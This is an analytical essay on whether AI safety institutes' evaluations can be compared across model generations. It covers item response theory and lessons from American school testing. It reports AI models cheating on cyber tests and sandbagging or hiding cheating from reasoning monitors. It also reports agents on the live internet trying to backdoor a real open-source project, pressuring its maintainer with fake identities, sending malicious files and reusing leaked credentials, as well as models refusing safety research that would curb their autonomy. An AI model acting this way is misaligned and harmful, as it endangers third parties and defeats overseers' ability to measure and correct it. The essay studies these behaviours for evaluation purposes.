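If models sandbag, meaning they deliberately underperform in tests, every other result in this record could be too low. The institute confirmed that models can do this when told to. To check whether they also do it unprompted, staff ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests. AISI reported that no model mentioned an intention to underperform, although a few detected that they were being evaluated and behaved differently.

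How reassuring this is depends on how many cases the monitor catches. If n runs produce no cases, a common rule of thumb puts the true rate at probably below 3/n, which is about 0.11% for 2,700 transcripts. That limit rises to about 1.1% if the monitor catches only one case in ten, and the institute acknowledged that models might be sandbagging in ways its monitor could not detect. The institute also pooled the transcripts, so the public can't compare older models with newer ones.

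The institute has tested more directly whether models sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models the role of research assistant in a simulated AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to help, for example with research that would reduce models' autonomy. An open refusal is much less worrying than sabotage, because the researcher knows the work hasn't been done.

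The institute first published results on the three Claude models in November 2025 and updated its methods for newer models in April 2026. In September, it tested GPT-6 Astra and observed no unprompted sabotage and very few refusals, according to Gooding in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. These tests are the closest thing to a series of behaviour results spanning 2025 and 2026. They have found no unprompted sabotage so far, and the series will be most useful if a later model shows it. The fall in refusals may reflect a difference between companies, since both models that often refused were Anthropic's.

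### How often models broke the rules

The rates from the July 2026 study of cheating are easier to compare. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to a goal by acting outside a task's scope or against its rules. An automated monitor checked the record of each cyber test for such attempts. Each model had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% of runs, The Decoder reports. The rates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview were 9.1% and 7.8%.

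If the runs were independent, each rate would have a standard error of about 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points. The rates for the three OpenAI models would be too close to tell apart, but the 6.3-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview would be about three times its standard error. Runs on the same task tend to resemble each other, so the true standard errors are larger. AISI found no clear relationship between cheating and capability, and thought cheating depended a good deal on how each developer trained its models.

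The study is a good starting point for a series because it used one definition, one monitor and an equal number of runs per model. Repeating it on later models would create that series, if the institute chose to do so.

The study also weakens the earlier finding on sandbagging. Models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and when asked afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. A monitor that looks for stated intentions would miss a model that sandbagged without mentioning it.

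In one cyber test, a mistake in the set-up made the task impossible. The model responded by running code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. It failed but set off a security alert. The institute published this account on 21 July, four days before an exercise began in which agents went much further.

### The incident of July 2026

The exercise ran from 25 to 28 July and compared an old cyber range with a new one. Seven models made 122 runs between them. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in early August. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

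Most of the incidents came from a single Mythos 5 agent. It tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people, and one left messages and account details that later agents found and used. The institute found no resulting harm. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within an hour.

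No agent escaped its sandbox. The institute had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named some systems as off limits, but did not explain how agents could use the internet. Some prompts also wrongly led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going out of scope.

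The missing instruction matters for measurement, because breaking a stated rule is different from failing to infer an unstated one. It does less to excuse the conduct, since a security consultant would be expected to know not to trick strangers into running malware. The faulty prompts also don't explain every case. In some runs, the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly and still went out of scope.

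The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) called 17 against 2 "a count, not a rate", because AISI had not shown that it tested the two models under matching conditions. AISI also gave the number of runs, which allows a rough rate. Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs, but that is only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved a quarter of the time would still have a 7% to 8% chance of nine clean runs.

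The runs also affected each other. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had reused an access credential that another company's agent had left publicly accessible. Without the earlier agent, Sol might have done less. A statistical test that treats the 122 runs as independent would therefore give too much confidence in the difference between the models.

Anthropic later restarted the task from one point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Everything before that point was identical, so this is a much fairer comparison than the original exercise. It still probably exaggerates the gap, because the transcript came from a Mythos 5 run that had gone wrong, and the other models had to continue a plan they had not made.

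The UK institute published its own follow-up in October. Researchers repeatedly edited the summary Mythos 5 received of its actions so far to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. It often agreed that the attack would be harmful and then went ahead, or wrongly concluded that the target was simulated. A simple lack of information is therefore unlikely to explain the attacks.

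### Was the behaviour new?

AISI wrote that it had not previously seen risks of autonomy and deception "manifest this clearly" in the real world without specific prompting. The behaviour may have existed before AISI observed it.

Internet access and disabled classifiers had been standard in the institute's cyber tests, so earlier models probably had similar opportunities. The institute had no monitoring designed to follow these runs as they happened, and it found the problem because the traffic looked odd, so similar actions by an earlier model could have gone unnoticed. Less capable models may also have made clumsy attempts that looked like ordinary failures.

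But others also saw such behaviour that summer. In July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a breach by agents that had broken out of an OpenAI test, and Anthropic reported that Claude models had got into three organisations' systems. Several testers found similar problems within weeks, which suggests that the models had really changed, although each disclosure also gave other testers a reason to look for such problems.

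Old transcripts could help settle the question. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute began auditing its past tests and had scanned around 40,000 transcripts by the time of its technical report. Anthropic ran a similar audit after its own incidents. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan and found no other cases as severe as the four the company already knew about.

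These searches resemble Pauly's remedy for shifting baselines in fisheries. For the audit to be useful as a baseline, the institute would need to publish the number of transcripts and cases for each model. Finding no cases in 40,000 runs would mean little if most runs came from models too weak to try acting beyond their instructions.

The record of tests with live internet access is unlikely to continue in the same form. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range without internet access. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the absence of a similar incident in those tests is no evidence that the newer models behave better.

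### GPT-6 Astra on a simulated internet

A simulation lets testers offer the same opportunity without endangering anyone. In tests that OpenAI described when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the UK institute gave the model hard cyber challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available. Other AI models generated the responses to its actions. Astra pursued attacks on out-of-scope software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet use. It did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) when the instructions explicitly banned internet use, according to Gooding.

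Later that month the institute published a comparison of three OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The institute had again switched off the cyber classifiers. When it rewrote the instructions to say only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

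These results cover successive models from one developer in the same simulation, so they form a short series, and they get worse with newer models. But the measure counts completed attacks, so it doesn't separate willingness from skill. GPT-5.5 may have scored zero because it didn't try or because it tried and failed. The institute thought the main limitation was that models may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently.

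The instructions also affected the rate more than the choice of model did. The explicit ban reduced Astra's rate thirtyfold in the earlier test, while the rates for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol differed less than fivefold in the later one. If the institute clarified its instructions between two generations of models, it could record a large improvement that came entirely from the new wording.

OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion, describing Astra as "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it recorded 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, Gooding reports. OpenAI stands to benefit from this result, but an outside tester, Apollo Research, also found an improvement. In its test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo cautioned that the low rates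 were not substantial evidence either way, because it had only three days for testing and Astra often seemed aware of being evaluated.

Both accounts could be right. Astra may behave better than Sol in ordinary work but worse when stuck on a hard hacking task. The table shows how much the rates depend on the test. A dash means these accounts give no figure.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
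|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute: attempted cheating in cyber tasks | 11.4% | 12.6% | – |
| UK institute: unsanctioned action on the live internet | – | 3% | – |
| UK institute: completed supply-chain attack in a simulation | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: going beyond the authorised target | – | 48% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate ranges from 3% to 48%, depending on the task and on what counts as a violation. The difference between Sol's 12.6% in the cheating study and Astra's 29.2% in the simulation looks like a rise, but so does the difference between 3% and 12.6%, which are both figures for Sol. Only comparisons within a row are worth making, and the longest row has three models.

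### What a repeatable measure would need

A series of tests on behaviour would need to give every model the same opportunity to misbehave, with the same simulated environment, tools, budget and wording about what is allowed. Since the wording matters so much, testers should run at least two versions, one that doesn't mention internet use and one that bans it. They should also include both solvable and unsolvable tasks, because the institute has good reason to think that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules.

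Each run should start from a clean state, so that agents can't find anything an earlier agent left behind. Testers would have to count attempts separately from successes and grade severity, since looking up an answer online and deceiving a stranger are very different violations. One score is not enough. Astra, for example, often requested permission before attacking, which the older OpenAI models never did, but it sometimes treated an automated reply as approval.

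The monitor's results also have to stay comparable from year to year. If it catches 60% of violations one year and 90% the next, the recorded rate will rise by half even if the models haven't changed. A model whose reasoning is harder to follow could have a lower recorded rate without committing fewer violations, and OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. The institute could keep old transcripts and score them again with each new monitor, while people check a sample by hand. It would also need to run older models again whenever the environment changes, as the two institutes did in 2024.

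Testers would need nearly 6,000 runs of each model to have a good chance of detecting a doubling in the rate of a rare behaviour from 0.4% to 0.8%. That is practical for short simulated tasks but probably not for cyber ranges where a single attempt takes many hours. For those, replaying one decision many times, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, is much more practical, provided that the testers choose decisions from several models' transcripts.

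Even a well-designed series of tests would cover only the misbehaviour its designers had thought of. Help Net Security reports that the institute built its Astra tests partly from what it had learned in earlier incidents, and called finding new kinds of failure an "urgent and open technical question". Developers can also train their models to pass a familiar test. So the institute would have to keep searching for new failures alongside the fixed tests, and report them separately, because the number found depends on how hard its staff looked.

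## What have the US institute's published evaluations shown?

The US institute, CAISI, has published only a small share of its evaluations. It had completed more than 40 by May 2026, but Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* counts five public reports between January 2025 and August 2026, all on Chinese open-weight models.

Those five may not be part of the 40. CAISI appears to have counted the evaluations that its agreements with developers make possible, and the developers it has named are all American. If so, the two joint reports of 2024 may be the only public results from the 40. CAISI also didn't say whether three rounds of testing on one model count as one evaluation or three.

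The institute's published evaluations focus on Chinese models because the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of them, and because testing open-weight models requires no access agreement. The institute must also assess American systems, but it mentions publication only in connection with Chinese ones. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments in June 2026. Two more reports on Chinese models nevertheless came out in July.

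### Five reports on Chinese models

| Published | Subject | Tests | US comparison models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 19 benchmarks | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Best US model solved over 20% more cyber and software tasks |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 8 capability benchmarks; censorship | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Best Chinese model so far, but behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 in cyber and software |
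| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 capability benchmarks; cost | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About 8 months behind the frontier |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 9 capability benchmarks; security; safeguards | Mainly Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Level with a US model released 6 months earlier |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (joint with the UK institute) | One exploit benchmark, one cyber range | Leading US models, unnamed in the text | Well below the US models, above GLM-5.2 |

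The 2025 DeepSeek report contains the starkest safety results. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents using leading US models. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. The researchers cautioned that their findings were preliminary and applied only to the areas they tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

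Some of those results were old when they were published. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that the institute tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. Publication has since become much faster. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July and published it nine days later.

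The December report gives mixed results for Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI (2025) called only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On Cybench, the set of hacking challenges from the 2024 joint tests, both models scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. But K2 Thinking beat V3.1 by 14 points on another cyber test, CVE-Bench, and scored 93.1% on a set of competition maths problems, the highest of any model in the report's table, including GPT-5.

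By July 2026 the safety results were more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and the model refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests even when testers added a jailbreak. The model refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, perhaps because those tasks didn't sound malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. Safeguards seem to have improved since R1-0528, but the two models come from different companies, and the published accounts don't show that they were tested on the same requests.

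The Kimi K3 report was explicitly preliminary. Its estimate of K3's overall cyber capability used only one benchmark, the 41-task ExploitBench, so it has a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 never reached the benchmark's most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the leading US models reached it on an average of 20 tasks.

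### How the institute turns scores into months

To estimate how far behind DeepSeek V4 Pro was, CAISI (2026) used item response theory, a method from exam research, to combine results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models into one ability score per model. It then found a US model with a similar score, GPT-5, and counted the months between the two releases, which gave a gap of "about 8 months".

On the ability scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

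V4 Pro's margin of error was 28 points. If GPT-5 also scored near 800, US models gained roughly 460 points in about eight months, so 28 points equals about two weeks of progress. But the margin doesn't cover the choice of benchmarks, which matters much more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old.

CAISI's choice of benchmarks was probably fairer, because CAISI committed to the set before seeing the results and included two benchmarks whose questions were not public. V4 Pro did much worse than GPT-5.5 on both, scoring 44% against 78% on PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, and 46% against 79% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The gap was only seven points on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public software test.

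The gap may be partly because DeepSeek tuned its model to well-known tests. But the secrecy of tests can't be the whole reason, because V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive, a set of hacking challenges that CAISI describes as public, scoring an estimated 32% against GPT-5.5's 71%. These three tests may also be harder for the model.

The lag also varies by subject, which a single average doesn't show. V4 Pro was ahead of Opus 4.6 on all three maths tests but well behind it in hacking. The average also depends on the weights, and CAISI weighted its five subject areas equally. ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract reasoning test with published scores, so it may have counted for as much as the three maths tests together.

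This makes it risky to read the next report as evidence that China was catching up. In July, CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, a lag of six months instead of eight. But the July estimate used 15 benchmarks and left out ARC-AGI-2, which could have moved the lag in either direction, and the written results don't include a new lag for V4 Pro on the July tests. The measured lag also depends on when US companies released the models available for matching.

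Others doubt the longer trend. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* interprets the May results as a widening gap, but notes that an independent index from Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant one. The different scales may explain some of the disagreement. A rise from 90% to 95% adds only five points to an average of percentages, but it more than doubles the odds of success and equals a rise from 50% to 68% on CAISI's scale.

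The two institutes agree more closely than their headline figures suggest. The UK institute's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag covers only cyber security, although NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presents it as a statement about performance in general. When CAISI looked at cyber security alone, it matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. The UK institute had made the same match on its narrow cyber tasks. This agreement is reassuring because the two teams used largely different tests.

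All these lags are measured between public releases. The institute has tested unreleased US models, so it presumably knows how far the best public models trail the best unreleased ones, but the published lags don't include that gap.

### Do the reports form a series?

CAISI's published evaluations partly provide a fixed point of comparison. The same four benchmarks appear in its reports of December 2025, May 2026 and July 2026, and the December report repeats the scores of DeepSeek V3.1. The figures in the table are percentages from the December and July reports.

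| Benchmark | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Best US score, December 2025 | Best US score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 54.8 | 56.2 | 73.6 | 75.3 | 66.7 | 89.6 |
| GPQA (science) | 79.3 | 83.8 | 90.4 | 91.4 | 86.9 | 95.5 |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | 86.2 | 93.1 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 91.8 | 98.7 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | 77.6 | 84.3 | 97.1 | 98.6 | 91.9 | 100.0 |

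Models now score close to the maximum on the maths tests, so these tests can no longer show whether either country is ahead. Scores also depend on the set-up. In July, CAISI ran the maths tests with a prompt from Z.ai, GLM-5.2's developer, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. V4 Pro's July scores match those from May, before GLM-5.2 came out, so V4 Pro was probably tested without that prompt. GLM-5.2's lead of one or two points over V4 Pro is therefore very weak evidence that it is better at maths.

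The matching scores also suggest that CAISI carried V4 Pro's and GPT-5.5's results forward instead of running the models again, as the two institutes had done with older models in 2024. This saves money but hides any drift in the tests, and there may well be some. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points, and the joint report with the UK institute put it at 24% six days later. Neither report explains the difference.

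CAISI has dropped or changed other parts of the series. Cybench no longer appears in the 2026 score tables, though CAISI still uses old results from it to calculate ability. The method for comparing costs has also changed. In 2025 CAISI found that one US model cost 35% less than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance, while in 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests. The 2026 comparison counted only tasks that both models solved, and just one US model met CAISI's conditions for inclusion.

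Censorship is the clearest case where comparison over time has been lost. In December 2025 CAISI expanded its set of questions about Chinese Communist Party talking points, and warned that the new scores were not comparable with the first report's. The 2026 reports have no such scores. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the commerce secretary that August whether the institute would test for this bias again. The official writing in Just Security claims that the bias is deepening with every new Chinese model. The published results give little support for that claim, since K2 Thinking's censorship rate in Chinese was similar to R1-0528's, and CAISI found K2 Thinking relatively uncensored in English.

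American models appear in all five reports, but only as comparisons. Their scores are still the best public record of how the institute's results for those models have changed. On SWE-Bench Verified, Anthropic's Opus 4 scored 66.7%, Opus 4.6 79%, Opus 4.8 87.1% and Mythos Preview 89.6%. However, this series is a by-product of the institute's reporting on China and would end if that reporting did. It also includes little about the weaknesses the institute finds in American models. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI.

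### DualChem

DualChem, the first test from the institute's partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, came out in October 2026. It has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and making chemicals. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. The knowledge is "dual-use", meaning that the same procedure could produce a medicine or a poison.

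Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. FedScoop reports that models typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly and the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, a score of 50% has a standard error of about two points, so the test can detect fairly small improvements. Scores are also low enough for the test to measure progress over a few more generations of models.

Scale wanted to know how much a model helps a novice. Accuracy alone doesn't show this, because a novice might misunderstand a correct answer or fail in the laboratory. The results on judgement are more directly useful. Models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question was, and usually answered even when they recognised that it might be dual-use. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

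Scale withheld the questions so that models could not learn them in training. Suppose that 120 of the 600 questions leaked, and that a new model memorised those answers but was no better at chemistry than a model that scores 50%. It would get all 120 right and half of the other 480, for a score of 60%. It would then appear ten points better than a 2026 model with the same knowledge of chemistry. If the questions stay secret, the 30 scores from 2026 can serve as a baseline for years.

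### Secret questions and secret scores

There is also a security case for withholding questions, since a detailed question about a dangerous procedure can itself teach something.

Outsiders can't check a private test for wrong answers or faulty scoring, and such errors occurred in the 2024 pilot with Singapore. The US reports rely heavily on one such test, PortBench. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI rejected this because GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, far below Opus 4.6. CAISI may be right, but Z.ai can't examine the evidence. The commerce secretary also used the first DeepSeek report to declare that "American AI dominates", which gives foreign readers a reason to want an independent check.

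CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so its private questions didn't stay entirely private. There's no sign that either company trained on the questions, but any leak this way would favor the American models and make the Chinese lag look longer than it was.

CAISI could reduce these problems while keeping its current questions private. The UK institute could run PortBench on a few models and compare its results with CAISI's, or CAISI could publish old questions when it replaces them. The detailed description of PortBench that CAISI promised in May would also help.

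CAISI can keep test questions private to avoid contamination and still publish the scores, because a developer can't train on a percentage alone. Security may be a good reason to withhold an unreleased model's cyber results, but it is a weaker reason once the model is on sale. CAISI already publishes such results for American models whenever it needs them for comparison with a Chinese model.

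## Can scores be compared when the tests change?

A test that never changes eventually stops being useful. Models may get so close to full marks that further improvement barely shows (saturation), or the questions may end up in the models' training data, so that scores rise without any gain in ability (contamination). A new test avoids both problems, but its scores can't be compared directly with the old ones, since 50% on a hard test can reflect more ability than 95% on an easy one.

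By the summer of 2026, the best models had nearly saturated CAISI's maths benchmarks and the UK institute's narrow cyber tasks. People who test schoolchildren have been replacing old questions for more than fifty years and have found ways to keep scores comparable over time. They have also made mistakes that AI testers could easily repeat.

### Linking an old test to a new one

The main tool is item response theory, which CAISI already uses to combine results from different benchmarks. It gives each task a difficulty and each model an ability, both on the same scale. In the simplest version, with one parameter per task, the chance that a model completes a task is

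P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Each extra unit of ability multiplies its odds of success by e, or about 2.7. (One unit is about 174 points on CAISI's scale, where 400 points means ten times the odds.)

Suppose every task on an old test has a difficulty of 2, every task on its replacement has a difficulty of 6, and testers want to compare two models.

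| Model | Ability | Score on old test | Score on new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 95% | 27% |
| B | 6 | 98% | 50% |

The old test barely distinguishes the models. If it has 40 tasks and each model attempts each task once, the three-point gap is smaller than its standard error of about four points. On a new test of the same size, the gap is 23 points, about twice its standard error, so the testers are right to switch. But if they run model A only on the old test and model B only on the new one, the published scores fall from 95% to 50%, which looks like a large drop in ability even though ability has risen by one unit.

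The testers can avoid this by running model A on the new test as well. Rearranging the formula shows that the natural logarithm of a model's odds equals its ability minus the difficulty. Model A's log-odds are 3 on the old test and −1 on the new one, so the new tasks must be 4 units harder. The old difficulty was 2, so the new difficulty is 6. Model B's score of 50% on the new test gives log-odds of 0, so its ability is also 6.

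If model A is no longer available, the testers can keep some of the old tasks in the new test as anchor tasks. Model B's score on the anchors gives its ability on the old scale, and its score on the other tasks then gives their difficulty. This works badly when the anchors are too easy. With 40 anchors, model B's log-odds are 3.7 if it fails one and 2.9 if it fails two, so one unlucky attempt shifts the estimate by almost as much as the real difference between the two models. With no failures, the formula gives no finite answer. The anchors therefore have to include tasks that the best models still often fail, so the testers have to build the new test before the old one saturates.

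A leaked anchor does more lasting damage than a leaked ordinary task. If model B has memorised the anchors, the testers will overestimate its ability and conclude that the new tasks are harder than they are. Every later model will then get too much credit for completing them.

The one-parameter formula also assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every model. This is only roughly true in AI. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, had uneven results in maths and hacking. Linking tests one subject at a time is therefore safer.

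### How American school tests kept a series going

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American pupils since 1969. Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, describes how its founders planned to report the percentage of people who answered each question correctly, instead of test scores, and to publish some questions after every round. NAEP could not reuse a published question, so it kept adding new ones, and the average for a topic covered a different set of questions each time. Fewer and fewer questions from the earliest rounds remained unpublished.

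In 1983 a new contractor, the Educational Testing Service, took over and introduced item response theory. Its staff extended the maths scale back to 1972–73 by comparing the log-odds of correct answers on questions used in both that year and 1977–78, much as in the example above. But they could not link the first writing assessment, from 1969–70, to the next one in 1984, so the writing series starts in 1984.

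From then on NAEP ran two programmes. The main assessment followed changes in what schools taught, while a smaller long-term trend assessment repeated the old procedures, including the tape recordings that paced pupils through the questions. The long-term assessment lets NAEP chart reading since 1971 and maths since 1973. The main assessment's trends go back only to the early 1990s, because its content changed so much then that it needed new scales. Where the two series overlap, their trends don't quite match, and NAEP warns against comparing their results directly.

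Keeping a test unchanged also causes problems. The 1970 maths objectives for 17-year-olds included calculating with a slide rule. The long-term series in science ended in 1999 because its content was badly out of date and officials couldn't see how to write comparable replacements. NAEP kept the reading and maths series going with a bridge study in 2004, giving both the old format and a revised one in the same round. Haertel reports that the results differed by only a few points.

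NAEP learned this caution from a failure. In 1986, reading scores appeared to have fallen sharply since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds but risen slightly among 13-year-olds. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out changes in how NAEP ran the test, and they could not estimate the effect of those changes from the existing data.

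An expert panel chaired by Haertel blamed the decline in scores on the test's design and administration. Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, reports that pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year and had to answer more background questions. One panellist, Jeanne Chall, who directed Harvard's reading laboratory, argued instead that the decline was real and reflected changes in teaching, such as the move away from phonics.

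NAEP tested pupils again in 1988 to find out whether the steep fall in 1986 reading scores was real. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990), in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, concluded that reading had declined only slightly by 1986 and had recovered by 1988. Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, reported that the steep fall probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Zwick (1992), in *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends*, also attributed it partly to changes in the order of the questions. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure," and recommended that new questions count towards long-range trends only after NAEP had used them in two consecutive assessments.

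The questions had stayed the same, so anchors were not enough to prevent the error. In AI testing, the context includes the prompt, the tools and the time limits. When the US institute changed the limits on one software test between its two 2024 reports, the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by sixteen points, even though the model was the same.

The anomaly took about four years to resolve, and NAEP still declined to report the 1986 results. Haertel told Rothman that if surprising results make "people look for other explanations, it's not doing us much good". An AI institute would have the same problem if it reported a real jump in dangerous ability and developers could plausibly blame a change in the test. But AI testers have a big advantage over NAEP because they can run a model from 2024 on a test from 2026, provided someone has kept the model. NAEP could not bring back the nine-year-olds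 of 1984 to take the 1986 test.

### What else changes between one model and the next

Testers may treat later models differently from earlier ones, even when the tasks are the same. The table shows how this would distort the apparent growth in ability if nobody corrected for it.

| Difference between earlier and later models | Apparent growth in ability |
|---|---|
| Later models get better scaffolds | Too fast |
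| Later models get larger token budgets | Too fast |
| All models get the same small token budget | Too slow |
| Only later models have their safeguards off | Too fast |
| Only earlier models have their safeguards off | Too slow |
| Testers use updated versions of older models but plot them at the original release date | Too slow |
| Later models recognise tests and deliberately underperform | Too slow |
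| Later models have seen the tasks in training | Too fast |

The UK institute spent two weeks improving its scaffold, which raised one model's score on practice tasks by nearly ten points and made the model much more efficient. AISI reported that its best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. At that level of performance, a budget of 2.5 million tokens with the better scaffold is equivalent to about 19 million with the basic one. Testers who fix the token budget but keep improving the scaffold are therefore giving later models more help.

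AISI found an even larger effect on SWE-bench, a public software test. In late 2024, the best scaffolds from outside developers raised the average success rate by almost 40%, though the advantage had since shrunk. Historically, new models with a basic scaffold had scored lower than the previous generation with the best scaffold, so someone comparing the two could have recorded a decline even though the new models were more capable.

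No single correction would make scores from different testing software comparable, because a change of software can raise one model's score and lower another's. METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK institute built. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the two on the same tasks. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's fell from 94 to 78, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. METR concluded that GPT-4o and o3 did better with Vivaria, because their scores across the tasks differed by more than chance would explain. The change in Sonnet 4.5's scores could have been noise.

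The token budget can also affect scores more than several generations of progress do. Raising the UK institute's limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' cyber time horizon about sevenfold. That equals 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the institute's estimated rate. If only the newest models had the higher limit, the whole gain would look like model improvement. But if every model keeps the lower limit, the newest ones run out of tokens before showing what they can do.

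The public has only general warnings about differences in safeguards and model versions. AISI disclosed that it had sometimes tested models with different safeguards from those on the public version, but it didn't say which results this affected. A refusal can look like inability in the scores, so readers can't tell whether the trend is overstated or understated, or by how much.

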